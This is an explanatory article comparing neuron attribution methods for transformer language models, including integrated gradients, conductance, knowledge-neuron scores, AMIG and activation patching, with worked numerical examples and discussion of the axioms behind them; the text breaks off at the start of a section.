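# Comparing neuron attribution methods in transformers: integrated gradients, activation patching and knowledge-neuron scores

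## What is a neuron in a transformer, and what could make it the right one?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given "The capital of Ireland is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Dublin". Researchers use neuron attribution to try to find which of the model's small internal units, called neurons, make "Dublin" more likely than "London" or "Paris". An attribution method scores every neuron's importance to the prediction. Researchers have proposed many such methods, and they often pick different neurons for the same prompt and answer.

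The Ireland prompt comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. The procedure traced the fact to two of BERT's 36,864 neurons, number 2141 in layer 9 and number 1122 in layer 10. Whether those are the right two depends on what "right" means, and researchers use the word in at least four ways.

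### From prompt to probability

A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it received. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Whatever layer 9 adds stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it.

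After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream at the final token, here "is", by an unembedding matrix, a step that *Failure by Interference* (2025) sets out in its background section. The result is one score for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total. (BERT does the same at the position of the blank.)

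*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) uses an invented vocabulary of four tokens to show how logits and probabilities behave differently. Logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. Adding 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others raises the first token's probability to 0.20. Adding 6 to the first and 4 to the others instead gives the same probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. So a neuron that adds 6 to the logit of "Dublin" can raise the probability of "Dublin" less than a neuron that adds 3, if the first neuron also raises the logits of other tokens.

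### The neuron and its value vector

The MLP block works in two steps. A first matrix expands the incoming vector $x$ into a longer hidden vector, and a simple nonlinear function acts on each entry. A second matrix, the down projection, then brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one entry of the hidden vector, after the nonlinearity and before the down projection. Its value on a given input is its activation. Written out neuron by neuron, the block's output is a weighted sum:

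$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,v_i, \qquad a_i=f(k_i\cdot x)$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer, $f$ is the nonlinearity, $k_i$ is the part of the first matrix that feeds neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is the neuron's value vector, which is its column in the second matrix. The formula leaves out bias terms, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes. In models with gated MLPs, such as Llama, computing $a_i$ takes an extra multiplication, but the sum over value vectors is the same.

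Training fixes $v_i$; only $a_i$ changes from prompt to prompt. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) therefore likens the layer to a memory, in the best-known reading of the formula: $k_i$ matches some pattern in the text, and $v_i$ holds the tokens that tend to follow it. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) makes the role of $v_i$ exact. If $e_w$ is the unembedding vector of token $w$, then adding $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream multiplies the token's unnormalised probability by $\exp(a_i\, e_w\cdot v_i)$. The derivation skips the rescaling that most models apply to the residual stream, but the paper checks that its findings hold with it. A neuron whose value vector points the same way as the unembedding vector for "Dublin" raises that token's unnormalised probability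 when its activation is positive and lowers it when its activation is negative.

They also asked graduate students to look at the 30 tokens most promoted by each of 120 value vectors in GPT-2. The students could fit 37% of those tokens to a recognisable concept, such as drinks, compared with 16% for random vectors.

Besides this direct effect on the logits, a neuron can have an indirect one, because later layers take $a_i v_i$ as part of their input. A neuron in layer 5 whose value vector has nothing to do with "Dublin" may still raise the logit for "Dublin" by activating a neuron in layer 10. Yu and Ananiadou call the layer 10 neuron, which contributes directly, a "value neuron" and the layer 5 neuron that activates it a "query neuron". A method that scores only direct effects will miss query neurons.

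Papers define "neuron" differently. Yu and Ananiadou use the word for the value vector, while *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) defines a neuron by its column in the first matrix. Both definitions pick out the same unit, because every neuron has exactly one of each. It matters much more whether one counts entries before or after the down projection. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, needed about 100 times fewer units when they used the entries before it. They hypothesize that the nonlinearity, by acting on each hidden entry separately, gives individual entries a significance that the output's coordinates lack. With a good attribution method, they also needed about as few neurons as units from sparse autoencoders. Many researchers train these separate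 networks to extract cleaner units because they think single neurons are too muddled to interpret.

### Scores, selections and cost

An attribution score is specific to a neuron and a prediction. The same neuron can score high for "Dublin" after the Ireland prompt and near zero for the next word of a recipe. The usual way to select a set of neurons from these scores is top-k selection, which keeps the k neurons with the highest scores.

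The rule has variants, which can select different neurons. Yu and Ananiadou keep the ten highest-scoring neurons in the entire model. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, keep the top k% within each layer, so they select neurons even in layers where none matters. Dai and colleagues keep every neuron that reaches a fifth of the highest score, then discard those that do not recur across different wordings of the same fact. Another choice is whether to count a neuron separately at each token position, as Arora and colleagues do when they treat the same neuron at "Ireland" and at "is" as two items.

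How a method scores neurons depends partly on how much computation is practical. Llama-7B has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 in all. The most direct way to measure a neuron's importance is to switch it off, rerun the model and see how the prediction of "Dublin" changes. Doing this for every neuron takes 352,256 runs for a single prompt, and testing every pair would take about 62 billion. Yu and Ananiadou say this amount of computation is why researchers had usually applied the more demanding methods to whole hidden states rather than neurons. Dai and colleagues' method took 13.3 seconds per fact, with nine prompts for each, on a model with about a tenth as many neurons.

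Approximation and screening can both reduce the computation needed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses a gradient-based score that takes little compute to select a broad pool of candidates, then runs causal tests only on those. This saves a lot of computation, but a neuron that the score misses is never tested.

### Three ways to switch a neuron off

Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with another value and observing the change in output. Zero ablation sets $a_i$ to 0, which removes the neuron's value vector from the sum. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a set of texts. A third option is to use the neuron's activation on another input, either a random text or a chosen counterpart such as "The capital of France is".

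These can give quite different results. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's value. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, either by making the input look like a different one or by putting the model into a state that never occurred in training. An experimenter studying what a neuron contributes wants to measure deletion alone.

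Zero is the riskiest replacement in this respect, since a neuron whose activation is normally around 3 may never be at 0 on ordinary text. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation requires keeping more components to preserve performance. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that zeroing an attention head changed the length of the residual-stream vector more than other kinds of ablation did. Li and Janson ranked the components of GPT-2 small by the damage from each kind of ablation, on a task where the model has to name the person who receives a gift. They compared these rankings with the one from matched counterpart prompts. Mean ablation and random-text replacement gave rankings that agreed fairly well with the counterpart-prompt ranking (rank correlations of about 0.83), while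 zero ablation's agreed much less (0.59). They also searched for the constant that does the least damage. For the median component, it did 11% as much damage as zeroing, and they argue that the other 89% of the damage from zeroing was spoofing.

Those components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks. A single neuron changes the residual stream far less, so zeroing it presumably causes less distortion, but zeroing several hundred at once could easily bring the distortion back.

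*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a counterpart prompt reveals only components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. For example, a neuron that promotes capital cities in general is probably about as active for France as for Ireland, so swapping in the French value changes almost nothing and the neuron seems unimportant. Zeroing it might well make "Dublin" less likely, because zeroing tests what makes the model answer "Dublin" over anything else, while the swap tests only what makes it answer "Dublin" over "Paris".

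### Four meanings of "right"

A neuron may be the right one because it is *necessary*, meaning that the prediction fails without it. A set of neurons may also be right because the prediction survives when everything else is removed, which makes the set *sufficient*. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other.

Arora and colleagues measure both with one fraction. Let $m$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, let $C$ be the chosen neurons, and let $\varnothing$ stand for the model with all candidate units ablated:

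$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{only } C \text{ intact})-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 1 means that $C$ suffices. The second measure, completeness, is the same fraction with $C$ ablated and the rest intact. Its ideal value is 0, because removing the chosen neurons should do as much harm as removing everything.

The two can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose neurons A and B each add 3 to the logit of "Dublin", which is 2 without them, and "London" is the only other possible answer.

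| Neurons left on | Logit of "Dublin" | P("Dublin") if "London" has logit 4 | P("Dublin") if "London" has logit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 98% | 73% |
| A alone, or B alone | 5 | 73% | 12% |
| neither | 2 | 12% | 1% |

With "London" at 4, the model still answers "Dublin" after losing A, and A alone is enough to produce that answer, so A is sufficient but not necessary. With "London" at 7, losing A flips the answer and A alone cannot produce it, so A is necessary but not sufficient, although A itself is the same in both columns. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this contrast as OR gates and AND gates, and they note that real models contain the OR kind, for instance backup attention heads that take over when an experimenter disables the main ones. The choice of measure also matters, because in the first case removing A lowers the probability of "Dublin" by 25 points, which a test that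 looks only at the top answer would miss.

A third property, *storage*, is whether the information sits in the neuron's own weights. This matters to someone who wants to correct or erase a fact. Ablation cannot establish storage, because removing a query neuron may destroy the prediction even though its value vector contains nothing about Dublin. Chang and colleagues instead train a small set of value vectors to hold a new sentence, then check whether a method finds them.

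The last property is *specificity*, which means that the neuron contributes to this prediction and few others. When Chang and colleagues tried to delete single memorised passages by switching neurons off, they had to exclude the bottom layer, because removing neurons there damaged the model's memory of all the passages. Such a neuron is necessary for predicting "Dublin" but has no particular connection to Ireland.

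### Neurons for a prediction and neurons for a concept

An older way to describe a neuron is by what activates it. For example, researchers might call a neuron a capital-city neuron after finding that it responds to mentions of capitals across many texts. That label describes a correlation between the neuron's activity and a concept, whereas an attribution score estimates how much the neuron matters to one output.

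Dai and colleagues checked their two Ireland neurons with the older method of looking at which texts activate a neuron. Among web texts that mention both Ireland and Dublin, the neurons were most active on sentences stating that Dublin is the capital and least active on tourist copy that only mentions both. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to the relation between city and country, but it doesn't show that BERT needs them to fill in the blank.

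The Llama study by Arora and colleagues has both kinds of evidence. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, found 257 neurons with high attribution scores, and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". Multiplying the activations in a group by a constant changed the answer for five of the groups. It did not change the model's top answer for the "state" group, even though those neurons had fitting descriptions and high scores. One neuron in the "say a capital" group has a description about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Rescaling that neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of 50 such questions.

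## How do integrated gradients and knowledge-neuron scores rank neurons?

Dai and colleagues found two BERT neurons for "Dublin" using scores that come from an older method, integrated gradients (IG). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced IG to divide a prediction among a network's inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question. To use it on neurons inside the network, a researcher has to choose which values to vary while computing the score. This choice can change the ranking, and Dai and colleagues probably varied different values from the ones their printed formula varies.

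### Adding up gradients along a path

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. Gradient times input is a natural first score because it equals the input's contribution exactly in a linear model. But neural networks aren't linear, and the gradient can be zero at an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 0, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. Probabilities flatten in a similar way, so once a model assigns "Dublin" a probability of 98%, slightly changing a neuron that helped produce that probability barely affects it.

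IG avoids the problem by starting from a baseline input $x'$, moving in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and collecting gradients all the way along:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance covered. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in output.

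With several inputs, the scores also add up to the change in output. To see why, let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at fraction $\alpha$ of the path. By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ is the sum of each input's gradient times the distance that input travels. Integrating the slope gives

$$F(x)-F(x')=\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha=\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i$$

Integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If the output is 0.02 at the baseline and 0.90 at the input, the scores total 0.88. Inputs that lowered the output get negative scores.

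The baseline should represent the absence of a signal. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for vision models and all-zero embeddings (the vectors that represent words) for text models. They admit that all-zero embeddings don't correspond to any real text, but argue that this baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. The choice of baseline affects every score. Against a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because its value equals the baseline, however much the model relies on its being black. Likewise, a neuron with a baseline and activation of 0 scores zero.

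In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points on the path:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i\approx\frac{x_i-x'_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\!\left(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. The software library Captum defaults to 50 steps in its neuron version of IG. Too few steps can cause visible errors. With 20 steps, for example, the function above gets a score of 0.9 instead of 1 if the software treats the slope at the corner as zero. Users can check for such errors using completeness, by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output and adding steps if they disagree.

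### Conductance: credit that flows through a hidden neuron

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended IG to hidden neurons. They kept the path from baseline input to actual input and used the chain rule to work out how much of each input's score passes through a given neuron. The total for neuron $j$, which they call its conductance, is

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

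Their implementation was slow enough that they limited one experiment to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then showed that the sum over inputs is unnecessary. Adding up the effects of all the inputs on $a_j$ gives the rate at which $a_j$ itself changes along the path, so

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{d a_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

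To compute a neuron's conductance, one moves the input in small steps, multiplies each change in the neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron, and adds up the products. A neuron scores zero if its activation never changes or if the changes never affect the output. The conductances in each layer add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, so completeness holds for every layer.

Scores that take less computation can make errors that conductance avoids. The activation alone can't show whether a ReLU neuron helps or hurts a prediction, because it is never negative. Gradient times activation can overstate a neuron's effect. Suppose a network's output is $\max(a-1,0)$ and the neuron's activation $a$ is 1.1. The output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the score is 1.1, eleven times the neuron's real effect. An earlier score called internal influence averages the gradient along the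 path but doesn't account for how far the neuron moved. If the neuron goes from 0 to −1 and the output equals its value, internal influence is +1 even though the output fell.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the four scores on an image classifier, treating each filter (a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image) as one unit. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters that a method ranked highest, removed them one at a time, and correlated the scores with the resulting drops in the output. Gradient times activation had the highest correlation, at 0.92, followed by conductance at 0.79, internal influence at 0.49 and activation at 0.07. The researchers attribute the top result to the test, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient and so favours a gradient-based score. Each method was also tested on its own top ten filters,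 so the four correlations aren't all based on the same filters.

Conductance did better in a second test. Dhamdhere and colleagues used each method to choose a few filters, then trained small classifiers on them to distinguish five kinds of image. With five filters, average accuracy across four such tasks was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. With twenty filters, the averages were closer, at 88% and 84%.

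This earlier work did not involve transformers, but *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) later applied conductance to a cross-encoder, a transformer that reads a search query and a document together and rates how well they match. The path again ran from a baseline input to the real one.

### The knowledge-neuron procedure

Dai and colleagues leave the prompt as it is and move the neuron. Its activation starts at 0 and ends at $\bar a_i$, the value it has on the real prompt. The output is $P$, the probability of the correct answer:

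$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=\bar a_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha$$

The procedure for one fact has four steps.

1. Collect several prompts that express the fact. Dai and colleagues used ParaRel, a dataset with templates written by experts, and dropped relations with fewer than four templates. This left 27,738 facts in 34 relations, with nearly nine templates per relation on average.
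2. For each prompt, score every neuron at the position of the blank, with 20 integration steps.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass step 3 in more than a certain share of the prompts. This share starts at 70% and moves up or down by 5 points at a time until the facts in a relation have between two and five neurons on average.

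Step 4 is meant to remove neurons that respond to a prompt's grammar or vocabulary, because different wordings of a fact should need the same factual neurons but different grammatical ones. However, all the Ireland prompts have the answer "Dublin", so a neuron that promotes "Dublin" in any sentence about Ireland would survive the filter. The worked example for "Paris" in *knowledge neurons*, an open-source reimplementation, is loose about what counts as "the same fact". It mixes prompts about the capital of France with one about the location of the Eiffel Tower and another about the country's most populous city. The project's to-do list includes adding negative examples, meaning prompts that express a different fact in the same way.

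Dai and colleagues identified an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. This average is poor evidence of how many neurons BERT uses for a fact, because step 4 adjusts the filter until the average lies between two and five.

To test the selected neurons, they set the neurons' activations to zero in one experiment and doubled them in another. For comparison, they ran the same pipeline using each neuron's activation as its score, which selected a similar number of neurons (3.96 per fact). The table shows the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

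| Score used to choose the neurons | Activations set to 0 | Activations doubled |
|---|---|---|
| IG | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Activation | −1.47% | −1.27% |

These changes are relative, so a 29% fall takes a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which may or may not change BERT's answer. The direction was consistent across relations, and the effect is strikingly large for about four neurons out of 36,864. But activation is a weak baseline. Nearly half of the neurons selected by activation for one fact (1.92 of 3.96) were also selected for a fact with a different relation, which suggests that many of them are active on most prompts. Gradient times activation would have been a harder test for IG and would have shown whether integrating along a path was worth the extra computation.

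The *knowledge neurons* project repeated the experiment on the version of BERT that ignores capital letters. Its example code uses 20 steps, a threshold of 0.3 and a required share of 50%. The results were similar, except that suppressing neurons affected unrelated facts slightly more than in the original. According to the project's documentation, some of the supposedly unrelated prompts may have expressed the same fact. The project also extends the procedure to GPT-style models, scoring neurons at the last position of the prompt. If the answer has several tokens, it runs IG once for each and averages the results.

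### Moving one neuron or the whole layer

In the printed formula only neuron $i$ moves, so $P$ is a function of one variable. Integrating the slope of such a function gives the difference between its values at the two ends:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=P(\bar a_i)-P(0)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues point out this special case of completeness for inputs. For a neuron, it means the exact score equals the drop in probability when that neuron is set to zero. One extra run of the model would give this score, whereas the 20-step sum takes 20 forward and backward passes to approximate it. The suppression experiment would also be partly circular, because it would remove neurons that the method chose because removing them lowers the probability. Only the combined effect of several neurons, and the effect of doubling them, would be new information.

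The alternative is to scale a whole layer at once. At each step, the software multiplies every activation in the layer at the blank by $\alpha$, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all 3,072 neurons. If $\bar a$ is the vector of the layer's actual activations, the score becomes

$$\mathrm{Attr}^{\text{layer}}_i=\bar a_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar a)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha$$

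The scores now add up, by completeness, to the drop in probability caused by zeroing the whole layer at that position. A single neuron's score need no longer equal the effect of zeroing that neuron alone, because the gradients are computed with the layer's other neurons scaled down too.

The two scores can disagree about when a neuron matters more. Suppose the invented neurons A and B, which each add 3 to a logit of 2 for "Dublin", are the only active neurons in their layer. When the logit of "London" is 4, zeroing A lowers the probability of "Dublin" by 25 percentage points, so the one-neuron path gives A a score of 0.25. Zeroing both neurons lowers it by 86 points, and the whole-layer path splits this equally, giving A 0.43. When the logit of "London" is 7, zeroing A lowers the probability by 61 points and zeroing both lowers it by 72, so A's one-neuron score rises to 0.61 while its whole-layer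 score falls to 0.36.

The order of neurons within a single prompt can also change between the two paths. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ and a baseline of zero. On the whole-layer path, both values grow together, so $x_1$ is always the smaller and receives the whole score of 1, while $x_2$ gets 0. On the one-neuron path, each value grows from zero while the other stays fixed. Each gets a score of 1 because setting either to zero makes the output zero. A third neuron that independently contributes 0.5 would therefore rank below $x_2$ on the one-neuron path and above it on the whole-layer path.

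Dai and colleagues' running time of 13.3 seconds per fact strongly suggests that they used the whole-layer version. With nine prompts per fact, a separate 20-step path for each of 36,864 neurons would take about 6.6 million forward and backward passes, or half a million per second, far more than their graphics processors could run with BERT. Twelve whole-layer paths per prompt would take 2,160 passes, or about 160 per second. The estimate in the *knowledge neurons* documentation, about a day to process ParaRel on a good graphics processor, suggests the same. For roughly 250,000 prompts, that is around 700 passes per second with whole-layer paths and two million with one-neuron paths.

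If this is right, the suppression result is more informative. Whole-layer IG does not guarantee that zeroing its top neurons will lower the probability, so the 29% fall is a real test of the method. It also makes sense that Chang and colleagues compare IG with Zero-Out, a brute-force search that zeroes neurons directly, in their test on planted neurons. Under the printed formula, that comparison would be almost redundant.

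The versions of IG differ in cost as well as meaning, as the table shows for one BERT prompt with 20 steps.

| What moves | What a layer's scores add up to | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| The input, from baseline to real (conductance) | Change in output between baseline and real input | 20 |
| All activations in a layer at the blank, from 0 | Fall in probability from zeroing the layer there | 240 |
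| One neuron's activation, from 0 | No fixed total, since each score is that neuron's own zeroing effect | 737,280 |

The limits on computation that Yu and Ananiadou describe clearly apply to one-neuron paths. Whole-layer IG on Llama-7B, which has 32 layers, would need 640 passes per prompt. That is a lot of computation for a large dataset but manageable for a few hundred prompts.

### Changing the baseline: AMIG

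A baseline of zero raises the same worry as zero ablation. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) argue that a zero baseline also ignores the differences between BERT-style and GPT-style models. Their variant, architecture-adapted multilingual integrated gradients (AMIG), uses a separate baseline for each word in the prompt. It replaces the word with a mask token in BERT-style models or an end-of-sequence token in GPT-style models, and takes the neuron's activation on the altered prompt as the baseline. AMIG then computes one score per word, adds these up, and divides the sum by the total for the layer.

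For the Ireland prompt, one of the paths would start from the neuron's activation with "Ireland" blanked out. The activation of a neuron that promotes capital cities in general might barely change when "Ireland" is blanked out but change a lot when "capital" is. The score sums over words, so it doesn't show which word mattered.

The method's printed finite sum multiplies the average gradient by the neuron's full activation, although the integral above it uses the distance from the baseline. This may be a misprint, but a program that followed it would produce scores that violate completeness whenever the baseline isn't zero. The method also divides each score by the layer's total, so a neuron in a layer with little overall effect can outrank a more influential neuron in another layer.

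Scores differ in size between languages, so AMIG sets each language's threshold at its own fraction of the highest score for the prompt. Chen and colleagues call the neurons that pass the threshold in every language "language-independent" knowledge neurons.

"Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons" compares AMIG with Dai and colleagues' method on multilingual BERT and mGPT, a multilingual GPT-style model. Each method is scored by suppressing and amplifying the neurons it selects. For each intervention, the average change in the target fact's probability is divided by the average change for a randomly chosen fact of another type. The score is the sum of the two ratios, and higher scores are better.

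| Language and model | Dai and colleagues' method | AMIG | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, multilingual BERT | 3.944 | 4.035 | 2% |
| English, mGPT | 5.207 | 5.603 | 8% |
| Chinese, multilingual BERT | 5.579 | 10.285 | 84% |
| Chinese, mGPT | 5.439 | 7.859 | 44% |

The English gains are small and the published figures have no error bars, so these gains could easily be noise. The Chinese gains are much larger, but AMIG changes the baseline, normalisation and threshold together, and this comparison can't separate their effects. A ratio can also rise because the neurons affect other facts less, even if their effect on the target fact doesn't grow.

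In the multilingual models and in ordinary BERT and GPT-2, Chen and colleagues also found pairs of selected neurons that they call degenerate. Suppressing both neurons in a pair sharply lowers the probability, but suppressing either one alone has little effect. A score that moves one neuron at a time from zero tends to miss these pairs because the other neuron keeps the probability nearly unchanged, whereas a whole-layer path can assign some attribution to both. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) continues the multilingual work with MATRICE, a version of IG that adds uncertainty estimation to look for neurons shared across languages.

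### Do the axioms single out IG?

Sundararajan and colleagues defend IG mainly with mathematics. They considered the usual experiment of removing the highest-scoring pixels and watching the prediction fall, but a large fall might only mean that the altered image looks like nothing the model saw in training. They found no experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from unnatural test data. So they listed properties that any reasonable method should have:

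- *Sensitivity*: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. A feature that the function ignores gets zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however they are built.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
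- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the change in output.
- *Symmetry*: two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values get equal scores.

A theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input, are the only methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second half of sensitivity. IG, which uses the straight-line path, is the only single-path method that also preserves symmetry.

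The restriction to a single path matters because Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a method that averages over several paths can satisfy all the same axioms. Shapley–Shubik, for example, switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages over every possible order. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with values 1 and 3, it gives each feature 1/2, while IG gives everything to $x_1$, and they call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Their remaining objections to Shapley–Shubik are practical, since the number of orders is enormous and many of the intermediate inputs would be unlike anything in the training data.

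*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives IG from four sets of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says these derivations strengthen the case for IG as the standard path method, but criticizes each proof for fixing the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also take the baseline as given, so they don't determine whether a neuron's baseline should be zero, as in Dai and colleagues' method, or its activation on a masked prompt, as in AMIG.

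Implementation invariance is also hard to apply to hidden neurons. It requires scores to ignore how a network is built, but two networks with identical outputs can have entirely different hidden neurons. One can still apply the axiom by treating a hidden layer as the input to the rest of the model, which gives the whole-layer path the same justification as ordinary IG. But this takes the layer as given, just as the original argument takes the inputs as given. Dhamdhere and colleagues do not claim a uniqueness theorem for conductance, only that it is a mathematically natural extension of IG.

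Completeness itself is open to dispute. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that it is appealing because each score can stand for a portion of the change in output. That makes it suitable for sharing out credit, but much less so for finding necessary neurons. If either of two neurons can produce the answer alone, neither is necessary, so a score that measures necessity should be zero for both. Completeness rules this out because the two scores have to add up to the whole change.

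There is also some evidence that satisfying the axioms doesn't make a method better at predicting the effects of ablations. Shrikumar and colleagues compared their efficient version of conductance with DeepLIFT, which violates the axiom of implementation invariance. DeepLIFT compares activations on the real input and a reference input and passes the difference back through the layers. On a handwritten-digit classifier, they took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, reset them to those values, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 256 for conductance and 146 for DeepLIFT. Conductance did no better than a single gradient multiplied by the neuron's distance from its reference value, which had an error of 255.

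Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the tie with the single gradient. They measured the output before the final softmax to avoid saturation, the problem that integrating along a path is meant to solve. Knowledge-neuron scores use the probability after the softmax, so integrating can help more there.

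## How does activation patching rank neurons, and what do its fast approximations miss?

Knowledge-neuron scores compare a neuron's activation with zero. Activation patching instead replaces it with the neuron's activation on a second prompt that has a different answer, then reruns the model to see how the output changes. This measures the neuron's effect exactly but takes at least one run per neuron. Attribution patching and relevance patching estimate the same effects from only three passes through the model, but their estimates are sometimes badly wrong, mostly because of how later layers process the change.

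### Swapping one activation

Suppose a researcher wants to know which neurons make a model answer "Dublin" to the clean prompt, "The capital of Ireland is". The corrupted prompt is a near copy with a different answer, such as "The capital of France is". The procedure has four steps, and the researcher repeats the last two for every neuron.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the output.
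2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save every neuron's activation.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one neuron's activation with the value saved in step 2. The later layers work with whatever this does to the residual stream.
4. Compare the new output with the one from step 1.

The comparison needs a single number, commonly the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted one, here "Dublin" minus "Paris". Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, favours this logit difference because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, though some unwanted preferences remain. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 small has to choose whether "Mary" or "John" receives a bag, and a fixed bias favours "John" by about 1 logit, when the total difference is only about 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped removes the bias. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in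 *AtP*, use the log probability of the clean answer instead, partly because the logit difference depends on a wrong answer that may be arbitrary. The ranking can depend on the metric and the corrupted prompt.

Researchers often divide the effect of a patch by the effect of swapping the whole prompt. If $m$ is the output metric, the normalised effect of neuron $i$ is

$$\frac{m(\text{clean prompt, neuron } i \text{ patched})-m(\text{clean prompt})}{m(\text{corrupted prompt})-m(\text{clean prompt})}$$

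If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a patch that lowers it to 2.4 has a normalised effect of 0.1. A value of 1 means the patch changes the output as much as swapping the whole prompt does, which here reverses the preference. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that grade responses, divides by the original difference instead, so its value of 1 means the patch removes the preference. Normalising doesn't change how neurons rank on one pair of prompts, since they all have the same denominator, but it can change a ranking averaged over many pairs, because pairs with a large gap between the two answers no longer get more weight.

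Averaging over prompts can also hide a neuron's effects. A neuron that makes the right answer more likely on half of the prompts and less likely by the same amount on the other half has an average effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues average absolute values in their fast estimates to avoid this cancellation. Averaging also shrinks the score of a neuron that has a large effect for one name or object and none for the others.

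### Two directions

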